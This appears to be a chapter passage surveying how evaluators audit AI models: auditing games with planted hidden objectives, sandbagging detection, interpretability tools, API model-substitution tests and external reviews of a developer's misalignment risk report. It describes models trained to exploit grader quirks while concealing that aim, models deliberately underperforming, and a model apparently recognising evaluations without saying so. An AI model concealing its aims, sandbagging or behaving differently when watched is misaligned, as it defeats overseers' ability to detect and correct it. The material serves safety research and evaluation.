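Researchers can measure how well evaluators find hidden properties by planting one in a model and asking other people to look for it, an exercise called an *auditing game*. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated graders that developers use in training, even when the graders rewarded things that were bad for users. They invented 52 quirks for the graders, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that include chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing all the quirks, then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited the rest and avoided revealing its objective when asked.

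Four teams that didn't know the model's objective had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed to find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model with unusual prompts and using tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity.

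A comparison of three teams with one is weak evidence. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. But it does show that people can find a planted objective in a few days, at least when they have good access and good reason to suspect one.

Later games used AI systems as investigators, which allows many more attempts. In July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave an AI agent interpretability tools and the same model to investigate. The agent found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

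In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied whether testers can detect models that underperform deliberately. One team trained some models to do this, and another tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Tests that used only the models' answers failed because some of the models convincingly imitated a weaker one. Examining the models' internal activity seemed more promising but raised false alarms. Training a model on correct answers usually restored its full ability, though this can also improve a model whose poor performance wasn't deliberate.

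In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalties or flattery. Their AI investigator did best with black-box tools that used other models to write many varied prompts. Some tools could find evidence when tested separately but didn't help the investigator, perhaps because it used them badly. How easy a behaviour was to find depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it, so a success rate for one set of models may not carry over to another.

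Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had more success with internal activity in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A language model represents each stage of its processing as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe such a list in words and another to reconstruct the list from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. AI investigators with this tool did better than those without it at diagnosing a deliberately misaligned model, and sometimes succeeded without seeing its training data.

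The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful explanation, so a description can be plausible but partly wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Using the tool, they also found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to believe it was being evaluated but didn't write this down.

In real evaluations, the evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a harmful hidden objective, and her method detects such objectives 42 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 6 per cent. If the method's success rate were 13 per cent, the probability would still be almost 9 per cent. How much a failed search should reassure her depends on the method's success rate on similar hidden traits, which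 she can rarely know.

### Checking which model an API serves

Evaluators do much better when they have a reference to compare the subject with. Many companies sell access to openly available models through an *API*, a service that receives prompts and returns answers. A company may store the weights less precisely to cut costs, or alter the model in other ways, without telling its customers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test for such changes in *Model Equality Testing* (2024).

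The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from her own copy of the published model. She then measures how similar pairs of answers are, for instance by counting the positions where both have the same character. If k(x, y) is the similarity of two answers, the difference between the two sources is

average k within the API + average k within the reference − 2 × average k between them

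Suppose the reference model answers A half the time and B half the time, while the API answers A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. Each pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average score is 0.58 for pairs within the API, 0.50 for pairs within the reference and 0.50 for pairs with one answer from each. Adding the two within-source averages and subtracting twice the between-source average gives a difference of 0.08. It would be 0 if both sources gave A at the same rate. To judge whether an observed difference might be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the source labels on the answers and recalculate the difference.

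With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent across a range of alterations, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tried it on commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights.

A company could try to avoid detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sends one in ten, a tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the substitution as if it sent them all. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on the text of answers often had difficulty detecting this kind of evasion.

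The tester can detect much smaller changes if the service also reveals token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Timothée Chauvin and colleagues asked for only one token per request and compared the average probabilities over time. They could detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

A test can be this sensitive and still not reveal a model's exact state. To show that a model differs from a reference, a tester needs only one reliable difference, but to identify the model's state, she would have to rule out every other state. Detecting that one training step has occurred doesn't show what the step taught the model. Matching answers don't prove that the weights are the same either, since two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units give identical answers.

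AI evaluators sometimes have a reference copy of a model, which teachers don't have for a student. Evaluators can then check with little testing whether a model matches the reference, but someone still has to find out how the reference model behaves.

### What outside reviewers can conclude

When a developer decides whether to release a model, no reference can show that it is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, on several claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report's stated limitations include that models may recognise evaluations more often than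 Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low".

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to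 think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed while Anthropic reviewed the text.

The judgment that the risk is low depends on what the models can't do. Tests are poor at establishing this, so METR relies heavily on other evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but called the evidence in Anthropic's earlier risk report inadequate to show it. METR was more persuaded by its own evaluations and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. If a widely used model can do something valuable,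 its millions of users will probably notice before long, so the absence of such reports is good evidence that it can't. This evidence isn't available for a model that nobody outside the company has tried.

Evaluators have less to work with before a release. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it had ten business days to test the model through an API. It ran only a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR combined these with trends from earlier models. This was a sensible use of limited time, but the conclusion depends on Anthropic's candour and on the new model continuing the trend.

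Evaluators can remain uncertain even with extensive access. METR had seen much more non-public data by the time it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

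Some researchers hope that evaluators will eventually work out a model's behaviour from its internal mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks seemed tangled mainly because of fixable problems with their design and with researchers' tools. If this is right, evaluators will have a much better starting point, but understanding each neuron separately may still not let them predict what billions of connections will do together.

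Two leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chooses problems by their practical value (Smith et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It used to aim for a full understanding of models' mechanisms but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so evaluators who read only the text may miss more.

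Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into words as a basis for monitoring its models in production. According to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
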